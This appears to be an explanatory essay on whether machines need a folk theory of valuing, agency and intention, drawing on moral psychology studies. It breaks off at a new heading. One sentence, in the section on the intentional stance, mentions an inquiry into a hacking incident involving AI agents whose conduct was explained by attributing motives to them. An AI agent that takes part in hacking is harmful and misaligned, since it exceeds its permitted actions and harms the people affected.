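# Moral competence in machines and the folk theory of valuing, agency and intention

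## The claim and the terms it uses

Moral competence is the set of capacities behind moral judgement and moral conduct. People expect it of one another, and several psychologists and machine ethicists (researchers who study how to make machines behave ethically) argue that a machine working among people will need some of it too. They think such a machine must interpret conduct roughly as people do, using everyday assumptions about what others value, whether they are agents, and what they intend.

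A care robot on a hospital ward might see a nurse give a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The robot has to decide what to think of her and predict what she will do next, and her movements alone don't give it enough information to do either. She may have misread the label, she may be following an order that a doctor changed a minute ago, or, in rare cases, she may want the patient dead. Her behaviour looks the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different response and a different prediction about what she will do at the next bed. To tell the cases apart, the robot must ascribe to her a mental state that a camera can't record, such as a belief, a desire or an intention.

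### Folk theories, norms and moral machines

People explain and predict behavior from beliefs, desires, values and intentions. Psychologists call the assumptions they use to do this a folk theory of mind, or just "theory of mind", while philosophers tend to say "folk psychology". *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) describes it as a conceptual framework that is in place before any particular act of perception. In Malle's example, a person pulls out a wallet in front of a cashier. An observer with the framework sees reaching and grasping and, with some cultural knowledge, paying, where an observer without it would see a larger object doing something with a smaller one.

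Gottlieb and Lombrozo, in *Folk Theories in the Moral Domain*, list the features that make a folk theory a theory rather than a rule of thumb or a loose association of ideas. It contains law-like regularities in abstract and usually causal terms. People use it to predict, to explain, and to work out what would have happened if things had been different. They revise it when new evidence comes in.

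A folk moral theory is the set of everyday assumptions that link norms, causes and states of mind to blame and praise. People use the folk theory of mind to conclude that the nurse misread the label, and the folk moral theory to conclude that a careless misreading deserves some blame, though less than a deliberate overdose. Gottlieb and Lombrozo observe that most researchers accept assumptions about the mind as input to moral judgement. They want to show that people also hold theories with moral content. In an earlier experiment, Lombrozo had found that people who endorsed utilitarian principles in general (roughly, that the best act is the one with the best overall results) were more willing to accept sacrificing one life to save five. This suggests that people's abstract commitments are connected to their quick verdicts. But Gottlieb and Lombrozo concede that little research has looked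 directly at whether a person's moral assumptions form a coherent whole, and the example they develop most fully is moral vegetarianism. It is therefore safer to use "folk moral theory" as the name of a body of assumptions, without claiming that they make up a tidy system.

A norm is a shared standard of what a setting requires, permits or forbids. In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle give two conditions that separate a norm from a mere goal or habit. Enough people in the community must follow the standard, and enough must expect and demand that others follow it. Checking the dose against the chart is a norm on a ward if most nurses do it and would complain about a colleague who did not, but it is a habit if only one nurse does it and nobody else cares.

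A moral machine is a machine with some capacity to follow norms and make moral judgements or decisions. This definition leaves open whether a machine could be conscious, have free will or be a genuine moral agent, which Malle and Robbins list as separate philosophical problems in *Modern Moral Psychology*. They note that research on moral machines has grown rapidly over the past ten years.

### How people read minds

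The standard test of whether someone can ascribe beliefs is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. A second doll moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Most three-year-olds say the box, but most five-year-olds answer correctly. Sally's belief has to be false because, if she were right about the marble, a child could answer correctly by reporting where it is, without thinking about Sally's mind. Adults constantly reason about beliefs in this way. Young and Waytz (2013) give the example of Lisa, who looks for her shoes in the garage because she forgot that her mother had moved them to the closet. Children acquire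 different parts of the folk theory at different ages. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, they have the concept of desire by the age of two, grasp false belief over the next few years, and do not distinguish intentions from desires before they are six.

Researchers have long disagreed about how people arrive at such answers. On one account, people reason from a theory, much as scientists do. They posit states they cannot observe, infer them from what they can observe, and use them to explain further behaviour. The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon defended the rival account, on which people simulate. They imagine being in Sally's place and attribute to her the thoughts that result. Malle considers the two accounts compatible. He takes simulation and inference to be two of several processes for ascribing mental states, and he argues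 that both depend on the same framework of concepts. Someone who simulates Sally still has to recognise the result as a belief. The difference may matter more for a machine than for people. People can simulate one another because they expect other minds to be roughly like their own. A robot's planning software is probably not much like a nurse's mind, so its designers would have to give it either an explicit theory of her or a separate model of a human being to run.

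### The argument

No single author makes the whole case for giving machines a folk theory. The version below is a reconstruction from several works, and some of the people who wrote them might want to change a line.

1. A machine among people must judge and predict conduct in terms they can follow.
2. Blame, praise and everyday prediction take ascriptions of valuing, agency and intention as inputs.
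3. Those ascriptions come from a shared folk theory.
4. So the machine must represent that theory and reason with it.

To value something is to consider it good or worth pursuing, which is more than wanting it. An agent is a thing whose beliefs and aims explain its behavior. An intention is a commitment to do something or bring about a result.

Bello and Bringsjord (2013) reach the first premise from philosophy. They point out that philosophers have no widely accepted account of free will, personhood or moral agency, yet any machine that makes moral judgements will need these concepts. They see little hope of a machine that always does the right thing by some general ethical theory and can also explain itself to a human partner. So they urge machine ethicists to work from the folk concepts and to let the evidence on human moral cognition constrain their theories. The folk concepts need not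 be correct for this purpose. A machine that lacked ordinary ideas about free will would have trouble explaining a verdict to the people who hold them, even if those ideas were confused. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) similarly set aside the question of what "true" moral competence is. They try to list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another, assuming that people will expect at least some of these of social robots.

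Most of the psychological evidence bears on the second premise. In *At the Heart of Morality Lies Folk Psychology*, Guglielmo, Monroe and Malle (2009) argued that blame is an ordered series of questions about an agent and a mind, not a raw emotional reflex. In their 2012 chapter, Malle and colleagues add that an organism without a theory of mind might still punish but could not blame as humans do. They cite studies in which people blame someone far more for causing a harm on purpose, such as burning a stranger's hand, than for causing the same harm by accident. People also use a theory of mind to predict behaviour. In an example from Young and Waytz, a car has just hit Barbara's dog, but Mike has not heard. An onlooker who knows this can predict that he will tell Barbara his favourite dog joke.

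The premise is too broad, though. Voiklis and Malle point out that moral judgements differ in how much they require knowing about a mind. To decide whether an action is permissible, people mostly compare the type of action with the norms, and the agent's mental states matter less. Judgements of wrongness depend more on mental states, and blame takes everything into account. Praise also seems to require less knowledge of the agent's mind than blame does. Kupfer (2026) argues in *Mental states* that people weigh evidence about the target's mind more strictly when blaming because blame harms the target and can provoke retaliation, whereas praise depends more on actions and outcomes. A robot that only flagged forbidden acts would therefore need much less of the folk theory than one that blamed people for them.

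Psychologists also disagree about whether these ascriptions come before blame. Some hold that people blame first and then ascribe mental states that fit the blame, which would make the ascriptions partly a product of blame as well as an input to it. Malle and colleagues reject this view, but it has serious defenders. The three ascriptions in the premise also do not have equal support. In Malle and colleagues' account, agency and intentionality each have their own step, while valuing comes in through the agent's reasons, as when people judge someone more harshly for acting from selfish or vengeful motives.

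The main source for the third premise is Malle (2005), who argues that people could not interpret behaviour quickly, or discuss each other's minds at all, without a common set of concepts tied to observable conduct. Part of his evidence is an e-mail discussion among autistic people. One contributor reported knowing faces down to the acne scars but being unsure what information about the people they were trying to process. Another comment was that, given time, it was possible to analyse someone and seem to get good results, but that some aspects of an encounter might become clear only hours or days later. Malle took these reports to show what social perception is like without the framework. They are also evidence against a strong reading of his view, because if slow analysis by other means can reach good results, the quick, shared framework is not the only way to understand people, even if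 it is the fastest.

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) illustrates why a machine might need the conclusion. It describes an imagined robot with a flawless ethical reasoner and a single rule, that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, so the robot refuses an order to destroy it. The operator then claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is green. A robot that believes whatever its operator says will knock the tower down. An improved robot trusts its own sensors but believes the operator's next lie, that the owner has given the tower away. A third robot stops believing its operator after any unethical order, but then an honest operator who forgot which tower was which cannot correct the mistake.

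The robot cannot tell a lying user from a forgetful one. Briggs says that to do so it would have to recognise whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will destroy the forbidden tower, and still wants the robot to carry it out. This is a thought experiment, and Briggs reports no trial with real users. It is a convincing argument that perfect rules do not protect against false inputs. It is less informative about the remedy, since a robot might learn to spot liars from patterns in their behaviour without anything like the human concept of a lie.

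This points to a gap in the argument as a whole. The conclusion follows only if a machine must represent the folk theory internally to produce ascriptions that people would accept, and none of the premises establishes that. Even sympathetic writers do not always insist on it. When Malle and Scheutz discuss whether a robot must care about people, they suggest that designers study which behaviours people treat as signs of caring, such as a willingness to help and to pay attention. They think that if the robot's actions show these clearly, the actions will count for more than the internal structure that produces them.

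### The components of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz have also done the most to say what a morally competent machine would consist of. In 2014 they proposed four components: a system of norms, together with the language and concepts for communicating about them; moral cognition and affect; moral decision making and action; and moral communication. The 2015 version makes moral vocabulary an element in its own right, which brings the total to five:

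- **Norms.** The machine has a network of concrete rules, mid-level principles and abstract values. Different contexts activate different parts of the network and change which norms take priority.
- **Moral vocabulary.** It has the words and concepts to represent norms, and to blame, justify, excuse or forgive.
- **Moral cognition and affect.** It detects violations and judges the people who commit them.
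- **Moral decision making and action.** It chooses what to do under the guidance of norms.
- **Moral communication.** It expresses its judgements, explains its own behaviour, and responds to the explanations of others.

The folk theory of mind matters most in the third element. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who took a t-shirt out of a store without paying. About 75 percent of people judge that she did so intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, they judge the act unintentional. A machine would have to start with a fairly high expectation that the act was intentional, then raise or lower it depending on whether the next sentence contains "needed" or "forgot". Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgement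 requires emotion, so a robot could perhaps make such judgements without it. But they warn that a coldly worded verdict on someone who hit a child might upset a human listener.

If moral competence is a set of parts, a machine can have some of them and lack others, as children do. It also follows that moral competence is different from moral agency, which scholars have tied to consciousness, free will and even a soul. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with obligations and a share of blame, if they perceive it to have norms and at least one of the other elements. This is a proposal about human perception, and experiments could overturn it. Some of their engineering advice is dated. Before large language models, they suggested building moral vocabulary from a structured list of keywords and finding the relevant norms with a sentence parser, but their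 list of elements does not depend on that plan.

### Judging, predicting and making oneself understood

The care robot might need the folk theory to judge the nurse, to predict what she will do, or to make itself understood by the staff. These needs are easy to confuse, and the case for the folk theory is stronger for some than for others.

Voiklis and Malle note that laboratory studies rarely have an objective criterion for a correct moral judgement, so they propose using the standards by which a community accepts or rejects blame. People accept intense blame when someone broke an important norm on purpose and without a good reason, and reject it when the violation was trivial or unavoidable. If those standards are the right measure, a machine must track them in some way to judge well. Someone who thinks moral truth is independent of what communities accept will disagree, and could allow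 that a machine might judge better by ignoring some of those standards.

A prediction that the nurse will repeat the error can be checked against what the nurse later does. People use inferred mental states to make such predictions, and Kupfer suggests that judgements of character rely so heavily on inferred motives because their function is to predict behaviour across many situations. This is evidence about how people predict, but it doesn't show that prediction requires a concept of intention. A program with no such concept might learn from years of ward records which errors tend to recur, and so predict quite well whether the nurse will repeat the error on the next shift.

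People expect reasons for an intentional act and causes for an unintentional one, and Malle and Scheutz argue that robots will have to follow the same distinction when they explain their own behaviour. The same applies when a robot criticises somebody else. If it reports a nurse for a dosing error, her supervisor will want to know what she knew, what she was trying to do, and whether she could have prevented the error. The strength of the criticism also matters. In experiments that Voiklis and Malle describe, participants objected to harsh criticism of mild offences but were more tolerant of criticism that was too gentle, so a robot that treated every dosing error as an attempted poisoning would itself break a norm.

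## Wanting and valuing

To want something is to be disposed to try to get it, to prefer it is to rank it above an alternative, and to value it is to consider it good. People usually want what they value, so they don't distinguish the three in everyday talk. But what people want can differ from what they value, as when they do something they themselves think they shouldn't. An observer who misses this difference will misjudge such people and may also predict their behavior badly.

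### What moves a person and what she judges good

In a 1971 article on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who takes a drug, hates taking it, and wishes the craving would go away. The example is a good test for any account of what people want. The addict's actions suggest that he wants the drug more than anything else, but what he says about his life when the craving is weak suggests that he wants to stop.

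According to Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), "what he most wants" can mean either the object of his strongest desire or what he values most. "Preference" has the same ambiguity, since a person can rank options by how strongly she desires them or by how much she thinks they are worth.

Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system from her motivational system. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge that an act is the thing to do, all things considered. The motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a great deal, because if a supposed value never inclined her to do anything, that would count against her having it. But they can differ, as they do in an addict. He takes the drug intentionally, yet Watson would call the act unfree because his own motivation stops him from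 getting what he values most.

Wanting and valuing can differ in two ways. Sometimes a person sees no value in what she wants. Watson's examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in injuring his opponent, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person sees some value in what she wants, but her desire is stronger than that value warrants. An addict might fit either description. One might see nothing good in the drug, while another thinks the high is pleasant but worth much less than his job. If both quit the drug, only the second would feel that he had lost something.

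Frankfurt had argued instead that the unwilling addict's craving seems alien to him because he has a second-order desire, a desire about which of his desires should move him to act. Watson objects that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why it, rather than the craving, should count as the person's own. He thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and form desires about their desires as a result.

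Watson admits that behaviour alone will not easily show what someone values. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. What people say is therefore important evidence, but they can sincerely mislead an observer. A strong desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that she calls its object good but regrets it the next day. Upbringing can also, for example, leave someone with an aversion to divorce that she expresses by calling it wicked, even though she sees no reason to stay in her own marriage. Watson does not count that aversion as one of her values.

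Philosophers have not settled on Gary Watson's account of valuing, and he later changed it himself. *Free Agency* ties valuing something closely to judging it good, but *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* cites him as arguing in 1987 that the two are different. It also lists many philosophers who think that valuing involves emotions as well as judgement and motivation.

Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, describe a further disagreement about what valuing is. In their example, Barak was a devoted partner to Abby but is now severely depressed. He no longer works through tensions with her, reacts to her good and bad news, or gives her needs any special weight, but he sincerely insists that he values the relationship. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, valuing consists in having enough of the right dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, so Barak has stopped valuing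 the partnership. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the partnership as valuable, and the dispositions are only its usual effects, so Barak may still value it. The disagreement matters for anyone building a machine, because a program that tracked patterns in Barak's conduct would have all it needed on the surface-account, but on the layer-account it would still need to infer the underlying state from those patterns.

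### Reading desire from what it costs

Observers often have only someone's choices to go on. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people interpret choices by assuming that others pick whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting the cost. In symbols, the utility U of a plan is its reward R minus its cost C:

U = R − C

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that observers assume a person will act only on a plan with positive utility, and will pick the best one if several qualify. They do not claim that people really maximise utility, and they note that utility theory fails to predict human behaviour in many economic settings. They compare the observers' assumption to intuitive physics, which is too simple but good enough for catching a ball.

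Under this assumption, the same choice can reveal a strong desire or reveal very little, depending on how much effort it takes. Suppose a visitor on a hospital ward fetches a blanket for a patient, and an observer wants to know how much she wants him to be warm. Her reward if he is warm is 1, 5 or 9, and the observer starts out thinking each is equally likely. The effort of fetching a blanket lowers her utility by 2 if it comes from the next bed and by 8 if it comes from the basement. Staying in her chair has a utility of 0.

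| Where the blanket is | Weak desire (R = 1) | Moderate desire (R = 5) | Strong desire (R = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next bed (C = 2) | −1, stays | 3, goes | 7, goes |
| Basement (C = 8) | −7, stays | −3, stays | 1, goes |

If the visitor takes the blanket from the next bed, the observer can rule out only the weak desire. If she goes to the basement for one, the observer can rule out all but the strong desire. A refusal is more informative when the task is easier. A visitor who won't reach over to the next bed must have a weak desire, but one who won't go down to the basement might still care a fair amount.

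Real people don't always choose their best option. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow for this by making the probability of a plan proportional to exp(U/κ), where a larger κ means noisier choices. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to turn the probability of an act given a desire into the probability of the desire given the act. With κ set to 2 in the blanket example, she can no longer rule anything out, but the length of the trip still matters. She raises the chance of a strong desire from 33 percent to about 45 percent if the trip is short and about 75 percent if it is long.

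Children seem to reason in roughly this way by the age of five or six. In an experiment by Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, an experimenter showed children a puppet called Ernie, who climbed a short box easily and a tall box slowly and out of breath. With a banana and a watermelon slice both on the short box, Ernie chose the banana. With the banana moved to the tall box, he chose the watermelon. The experimenter then asked which treat Ernie liked most. Ernie had picked each treat once, so a child who simply counted choices would have had no reason to favour either. Twelve of the 16 children said the banana, the treat he had chosen when the costs were equal. (The experimenters varied which treat played which part.)

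The children might have been naming whichever treat had moved. To check, the experimenters ran a control with another 16 children, in which the treats lay on the table beside the boxes and Ernie had nothing to climb. Only 7 of those children picked the corresponding treat, about what guessing would produce. The samples are small, and if all 16 children in the main condition had guessed, 12 or more would have been right about 4 percent of the time. But *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, 2015), the journal version, reports four experiments with 96 children, who could also infer how well a puppet climbed from what it liked and what it chose.

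The calculus measures how strongly an outcome moves someone, which isn't enough to show what that person values. If the unwilling addict sells his car to buy the drug, an observer who treats the drug as the reward and the car as the cost will conclude that the drug is worth a great deal to him. That conclusion is correct about his motivation but close to the opposite of the truth about what he values.

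The observer could instead suppose that the addict gives a high reward to being sober but an even higher cost to abstaining, because withdrawal is so painful. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that the same behaviour can be broken down into costs and rewards in several ways. They think people assume that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding unless that fails to explain what they see. Costs also differ from person to person. Barak may be neglecting Abby because depression has made every effort harder, even though he values the relationship as much as before. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, even two-year-olds allowed for such differences. When two puppets refused to help, the children judged the one who found the task difficult to be nicer. The calculus can therefore represent both the addict's values and Barak's, but their choices alone don't show which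 breakdown is right. An observer would need other evidence, including what they say.

### Whether goodness counts towards valuing

On Watson's account, an observer should work out what someone values from that person's judgements, whether or not the observer agrees with them. In a 2009 paper on the ordinary concept of valuing, Joshua Knobe and Erica Preston-Roedder (then publishing as Erica Roedder) tested whether people do this. They found that whether people agree with someone's judgements affects what they think that person values.

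*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reprints a pair of stories about a man named Jim. In the first, Jim lives in a culture where most people believe in racial equality, and he agrees that he ought to advance everyone's interests equally. He sometimes feels a pull the other way, acts on it, and ends up fostering discrimination. He wishes he could stop feeling it. In the second, Jim lives in an extremely racist culture and believes that he ought to favour his own race, but he feels a pull towards equality. He sometimes gives in to it and wishes he didn't feel it.

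The two Jims have the same psychological structure. Each believes one thing, feels drawn to the opposite, sometimes acts on that feeling and wants to be rid of it. If valuing something means endorsing it on reflection, neither Jim values what he is drawn to. But people tended to say that the first Jim did not value racial discrimination and that the second did value racial equality.

Watson's remarks on upbringing can't explain the difference by themselves. The racist Jim and the egalitarian Jim each share the beliefs of their culture. If the racist Jim's beliefs were never really his values because he merely absorbed them from his culture, the same would be true of the egalitarian Jim's.

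In another study by the same two researchers, two groups read the same story about Susan, who had a religious upbringing but became an atheist at college. She now believes that premarital sex is acceptable and wants to have it with her fiancé, but she feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. Members of a Mormon Bible study group, who thought it good to refrain from premarital sex, said that Susan valued refraining, while people in a Manhattan park, who were neutral about it, did not. This result is harder to explain away than the one from the pair of stories about Jim, because differences in wording can't account for it. However, the two groups surely differed in more than their views on sex, and they may have had different experience of people like Susan.

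Knobe and Preston-Roedder concluded that goodness is part of the concept of valuing. They saw valuing as a cluster of features, such as believing a thing good, having some motivation to promote it and feeling guilty for neglecting it. None of these is necessary or sufficient, and the actual goodness of the thing is another feature that counts toward valuing. Knobe makes this part of a general view in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*. He argues that moral considerations belong to people's basic competence in understanding minds, whereas many psychologists had supposed that people understand minds much as a scientist would and that moral opinions only interfere. He reports that moral considerations also affect whether people say that someone desired something, decided on it or did it intentionally, and he takes this breadth as support for his view.

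Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, accepts that people more readily ascribe valuing when they approve of its object, but denies that this shows anything about the concept of valuing. He appeals to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. To make sense of someone, an interpreter tries to see her as consistent, as mostly right about the facts, and as caring about what is good. When her attitudes conflict, the interpreter makes assumptions about the rest of her psychology that resolve the conflict in favour of the good.

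In the draft Kauppinen was replying to, the man in the stories is called George and also feels guilt. Kauppinen suggests that readers see the racist George as another Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in the runaway slave Jim but treats him as a friend. They imagine that George has met people of other races, noticed how they suffer, and begun to doubt what he learned as a boy. They find no comparable story for an egalitarian whose guilt pulls him towards racism, so they treat his guilt as a glitch. Readers therefore attribute different mental states to the two Georges before they answer. On this reading, facts about George alone make "George values equality" true or false, and the reader's morality only affects her guess at those facts.

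Kauppinen proposed testing this by asking readers whether George probably feels bad when someone of any race is in pain, or whether he has doubts about his moral beliefs. If charity explains the effect, readers who agree should be more likely to say that he values equality. Kauppinen reported no results. His explanation of why guilt sways readers also can't fully account for the asymmetry, because Newman and colleagues found it with the text they reprint, which doesn't mention guilt.

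Newman and colleagues list Gonnerman's 2008 reply among the proposed explanations of the effect. Gonnerman studied how people ascribe desires and moral beliefs, and argued that the results undermine the claim about the concept of valuing. He suggested that the ascriptions come from biases built into the way people interpret others. A general bias of this kind would affect many mental-state ascriptions, but Knobe's view predicts this too, so finding the effect in more of them doesn't decide between the two views. The views differ on whether people who ascribe states in this way are making a mistake.

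### The good true self

Newman and colleagues offered a single explanation for several of these findings. People often distinguish a person's true self, who she is deep down, from more superficial parts of her. In an earlier study, Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe had found that people don't consistently identify the true self with either reason or spontaneous feeling. Some participants read about a man who felt disgust at homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but believed on reflection that this was wrong. Liberals tended to see the accepting belief as part of the man's true self but not the condemning one, and conservatives showed the reverse pattern.

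Newman and colleagues concluded that people assume others have a true self that is good by the moral standards of whoever is judging. They proposed that people count a state as valuing to the extent that they think it belongs to this self. Most people see the racist Jim's pull towards equality as part of who he really is, but see the egalitarian Jim's pull towards discrimination as foreign to him.

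To test this, Newman and colleagues reused materials from earlier studies, which gave them less freedom to tune a story until it produced the result they wanted. They found the asymmetry again, and participants' judgements about the true self statistically accounted for it. That analysis can't by itself establish which judgement came first, since people might decide what Jim values and then describe his true self to match. In the last of the five experiments, the researchers therefore manipulated beliefs about the true self directly and measured the effect on judgements about what a person values. They conclude from the whole series that the belief in a good true self causes the asymmetry.

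If they are right, Kauppinen was close, since he also concluded that people ascribe to Susan the values they think are anchored in her true self. The moral element would then come from an assumption about what people are like, and the concept of valuing could remain purely psychological. Knobe could still reply that an assumption so widespread, and so regularly used in ascribing values, is part of the competence rather than a distortion of it.

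### What a preference ordering leaves out

To predict some choices, a machine has to represent what people endorse separately from what motivates them. A single preference ordering, a list of outcomes from most to least preferred, would be enough to predict many ordinary choices, but it would fail with a nurse who steals opioid tablets from the ward's drug cabinet and is desperate to stop. An ordering inferred from her thefts puts the tablets above her job and gives no reason to expect her to ask a colleague to keep the key. She may well do that because she rejects her own craving.

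The machine also has to represent both sides of the nurse's conflict separately, because averaging them would wrongly describe her as mildly liking opioids. She may give in to the craving at the end of a night shift and resist it at a morning meeting with her supervisor, so the machine needs to model which circumstances favour each side. It should give more weight to what she says on a calm morning than to what she says in withdrawal, though Watson's points about self-deception and upbringing apply to what she says when calm too.

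Third, the machine needs a moral view, or at least knowledge of the moral views of the people around it. If it tells the Mormon readers that Susan does not value abstinence, they will think it has misunderstood her, and the Manhattan readers will object if it says she does. So the machine has to know its audience to make itself understood.

Whether the machine should hold a moral view itself depends on which interpretation of the studies is right. If goodness is part of the concept of valuing, a machine with no moral view can't fully apply the word "values" as people do. If the effect is a bias, the machine should use it to predict what observers will say about the nurse, but not what she will do. The charity explanation falls somewhere between these two. Kauppinen argues that most people do recognise basic moral reasons, so assuming that a stranger cares about the good will usually be accurate.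 A machine could start with that assumption and drop it when someone's conduct suggests otherwise.

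## What counts as an agent

An agent is anything whose beliefs and aims explain its conduct. A nurse who gives a wrong dose is an agent, and so is a patient who spits out a tablet. An infusion pump is a less clear case. A doctor may say that the pump "thinks" the line is blocked, though she knows that a pressure sensor has tripped. People usually decide whether something is an agent without noticing that they are doing so, and only then ask what it values or intends.

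### Agents, causes and moral agents

Many causes are not agents. A wet floor can cause a fall, but people don't think the floor wanted anything. *Lost in the crowd* (2013) notes that people can also attribute a mind to something without treating it as the cause of anything. The word "blame" tends to obscure the difference between causes and agents. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) point out that someone can blame her lateness on a traffic jam without thinking that the jam is blameworthy.

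Living things and agents are also different groups. People rarely explain a potted plant's growth in terms of beliefs, but they readily say that a company, which is not alive, wants to enter a new market.

A moral agent is an agent that people can properly blame, and a moral patient is anything that someone can wrong. A two-year-old visitor who pulls at a drip because he wants the shiny tube is an agent, but hardly anyone would blame him as they would an adult. A man under general anaesthetic isn't doing anything, yet a surgeon who neglects him wrongs him. Most adults are both moral agents and patients, which makes the two easy to confuse. A care robot that confused them might conclude that nobody can wrong the unconscious man because he can't be blamed.

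### What makes people see an agent

People can see something as an agent just from the way it moves. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people, who chased, fought and hid from one another. The shapes had no faces or limbs, so the students must have relied on the shapes' movement.

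Having a face probably also helps a machine count as an agent. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) suspect in *When robots appear to have a mind* that psychological theories about how people understand each other will extend to robots, since most robots either move on their own in hard-to-predict ways or look like something a person could connect with socially.

Infants seem to be sensitive to whether a movement is an efficient way to reach a goal, as well as to the movement itself. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. They then removed the barrier. In one test the small circle made the same jump, and in another it went straight to the larger circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise, even though they had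 seen it many times and the straight path was new. Infants in a control group, who had first watched the same jump with the barrier off to one side and nothing to jump over, did not look longer at the jump.

Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal in its circumstances. They did not think this required any concept of belief or desire, since the goal, the obstacle and the action are all visible. A one-year-old may therefore recognise agents years before she can pass a false-belief task. This expectation resembles the cost-and-reward reasoning that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues later described in older children.

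### When a belief-desire explanation pays

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do, one of which is to see it as an agent. Stuart and Kneer illustrate them with cars. The physical stance uses the laws of nature, as when an engineer explains an engine by the chemistry of burning petrol. The design stance uses knowledge of how the parts should work, so a driver can predict that pressing the pedal will open a valve and make the car go faster. The intentional stance, which treats the thing as an agent, uses beliefs and desires, as when someone sees a self-driving car's indicator flash and says that it "wants" to change lanes.

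To take the intentional stance towards something, an observer assumes that it is rational. She works out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. This works for almost anything if she is willing to attribute suitable beliefs and wants to it. Dennett's example was a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. An observer who assumes this will correctly predict that the lectern won't move, but she could have predicted that just from knowing it is a piece of furniture. The stance is far more useful with a chess program, because a player who assumes that the program wants to win can often predict its next move, while working through the code would take her years.

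The stance can also mislead. Stuart and Kneer note that people who take it may regularly mispredict a robot that cannot do something that would be natural for a human with the same objectives. A patient who assumes that a care robot wants to help might expect it to catch her if she falls, even though its arms can only carry trays.

People can take the stance towards a thing without believing that it has a mind. Theriault and Young (2014) write that people can think of a clock or a car as having its own agenda while understanding that real mental states might need a brain. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way, which many philosophers reject. Investigators use the stance without settling that dispute. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an AI evaluation organisation's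 inquiry into a hacking incident, explained AI agents' conduct by attributing a motive to them.

### Agency and experience

People think that minds differ in kind and degree, although the intentional stance makes agency look like a yes-or-no matter. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, surveyed 2,399 people about characters that included a baby, a frog, a robot and God. Respondents compared two characters at a time on a single capacity, such as the ability to feel joy.

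Two dimensions, which Gray and colleagues called experience and agency, accounted for most of the pattern in the answers. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain, desire and joy. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, God high on agency and low on experience, and the robot around the middle on agency but near the bottom on experience. They thought characters high in agency were more deserving of punishment for wrongdoing, and they were more reluctant to harm those high in experience. Agency therefore corresponds fairly well to being a moral agent, and experience to being a moral patient.

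Respondents' ratings of agency match the everyday sense of "agent" less well. A frog that aims its tongue at a fly is an agent, but respondents rated frogs low on agency. Desire, which is half of any belief-desire explanation, belongs to the other dimension.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, argue that the survey showed how people compare beings, and that it did not show how they divide up the mind. In their first study, each participant rated a single character, either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. Weisman and colleagues then looked at which capacities went together. They found three clusters, and found them again in three further studies:

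- **Body:** hunger, pain, tiredness, desires.
- **Heart:** guilt, pride, telling right from wrong, self-restraint.
- **Mind:** seeing, remembering, making choices, working toward a goal.

When Weisman and colleagues used the original method of comparing characters, they found the original two dimensions again, so both results seem sound, and which one appears depends on the method. The three clusters are more useful for separating agents from moral agents. Working toward a goal falls in the mind cluster and moral self-control in the heart cluster, so a person can easily think that a robot pursues goals without thinking that it could feel guilty or restrain itself. "Having intentions" did not belong clearly to any of the three.

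### Choosing freely

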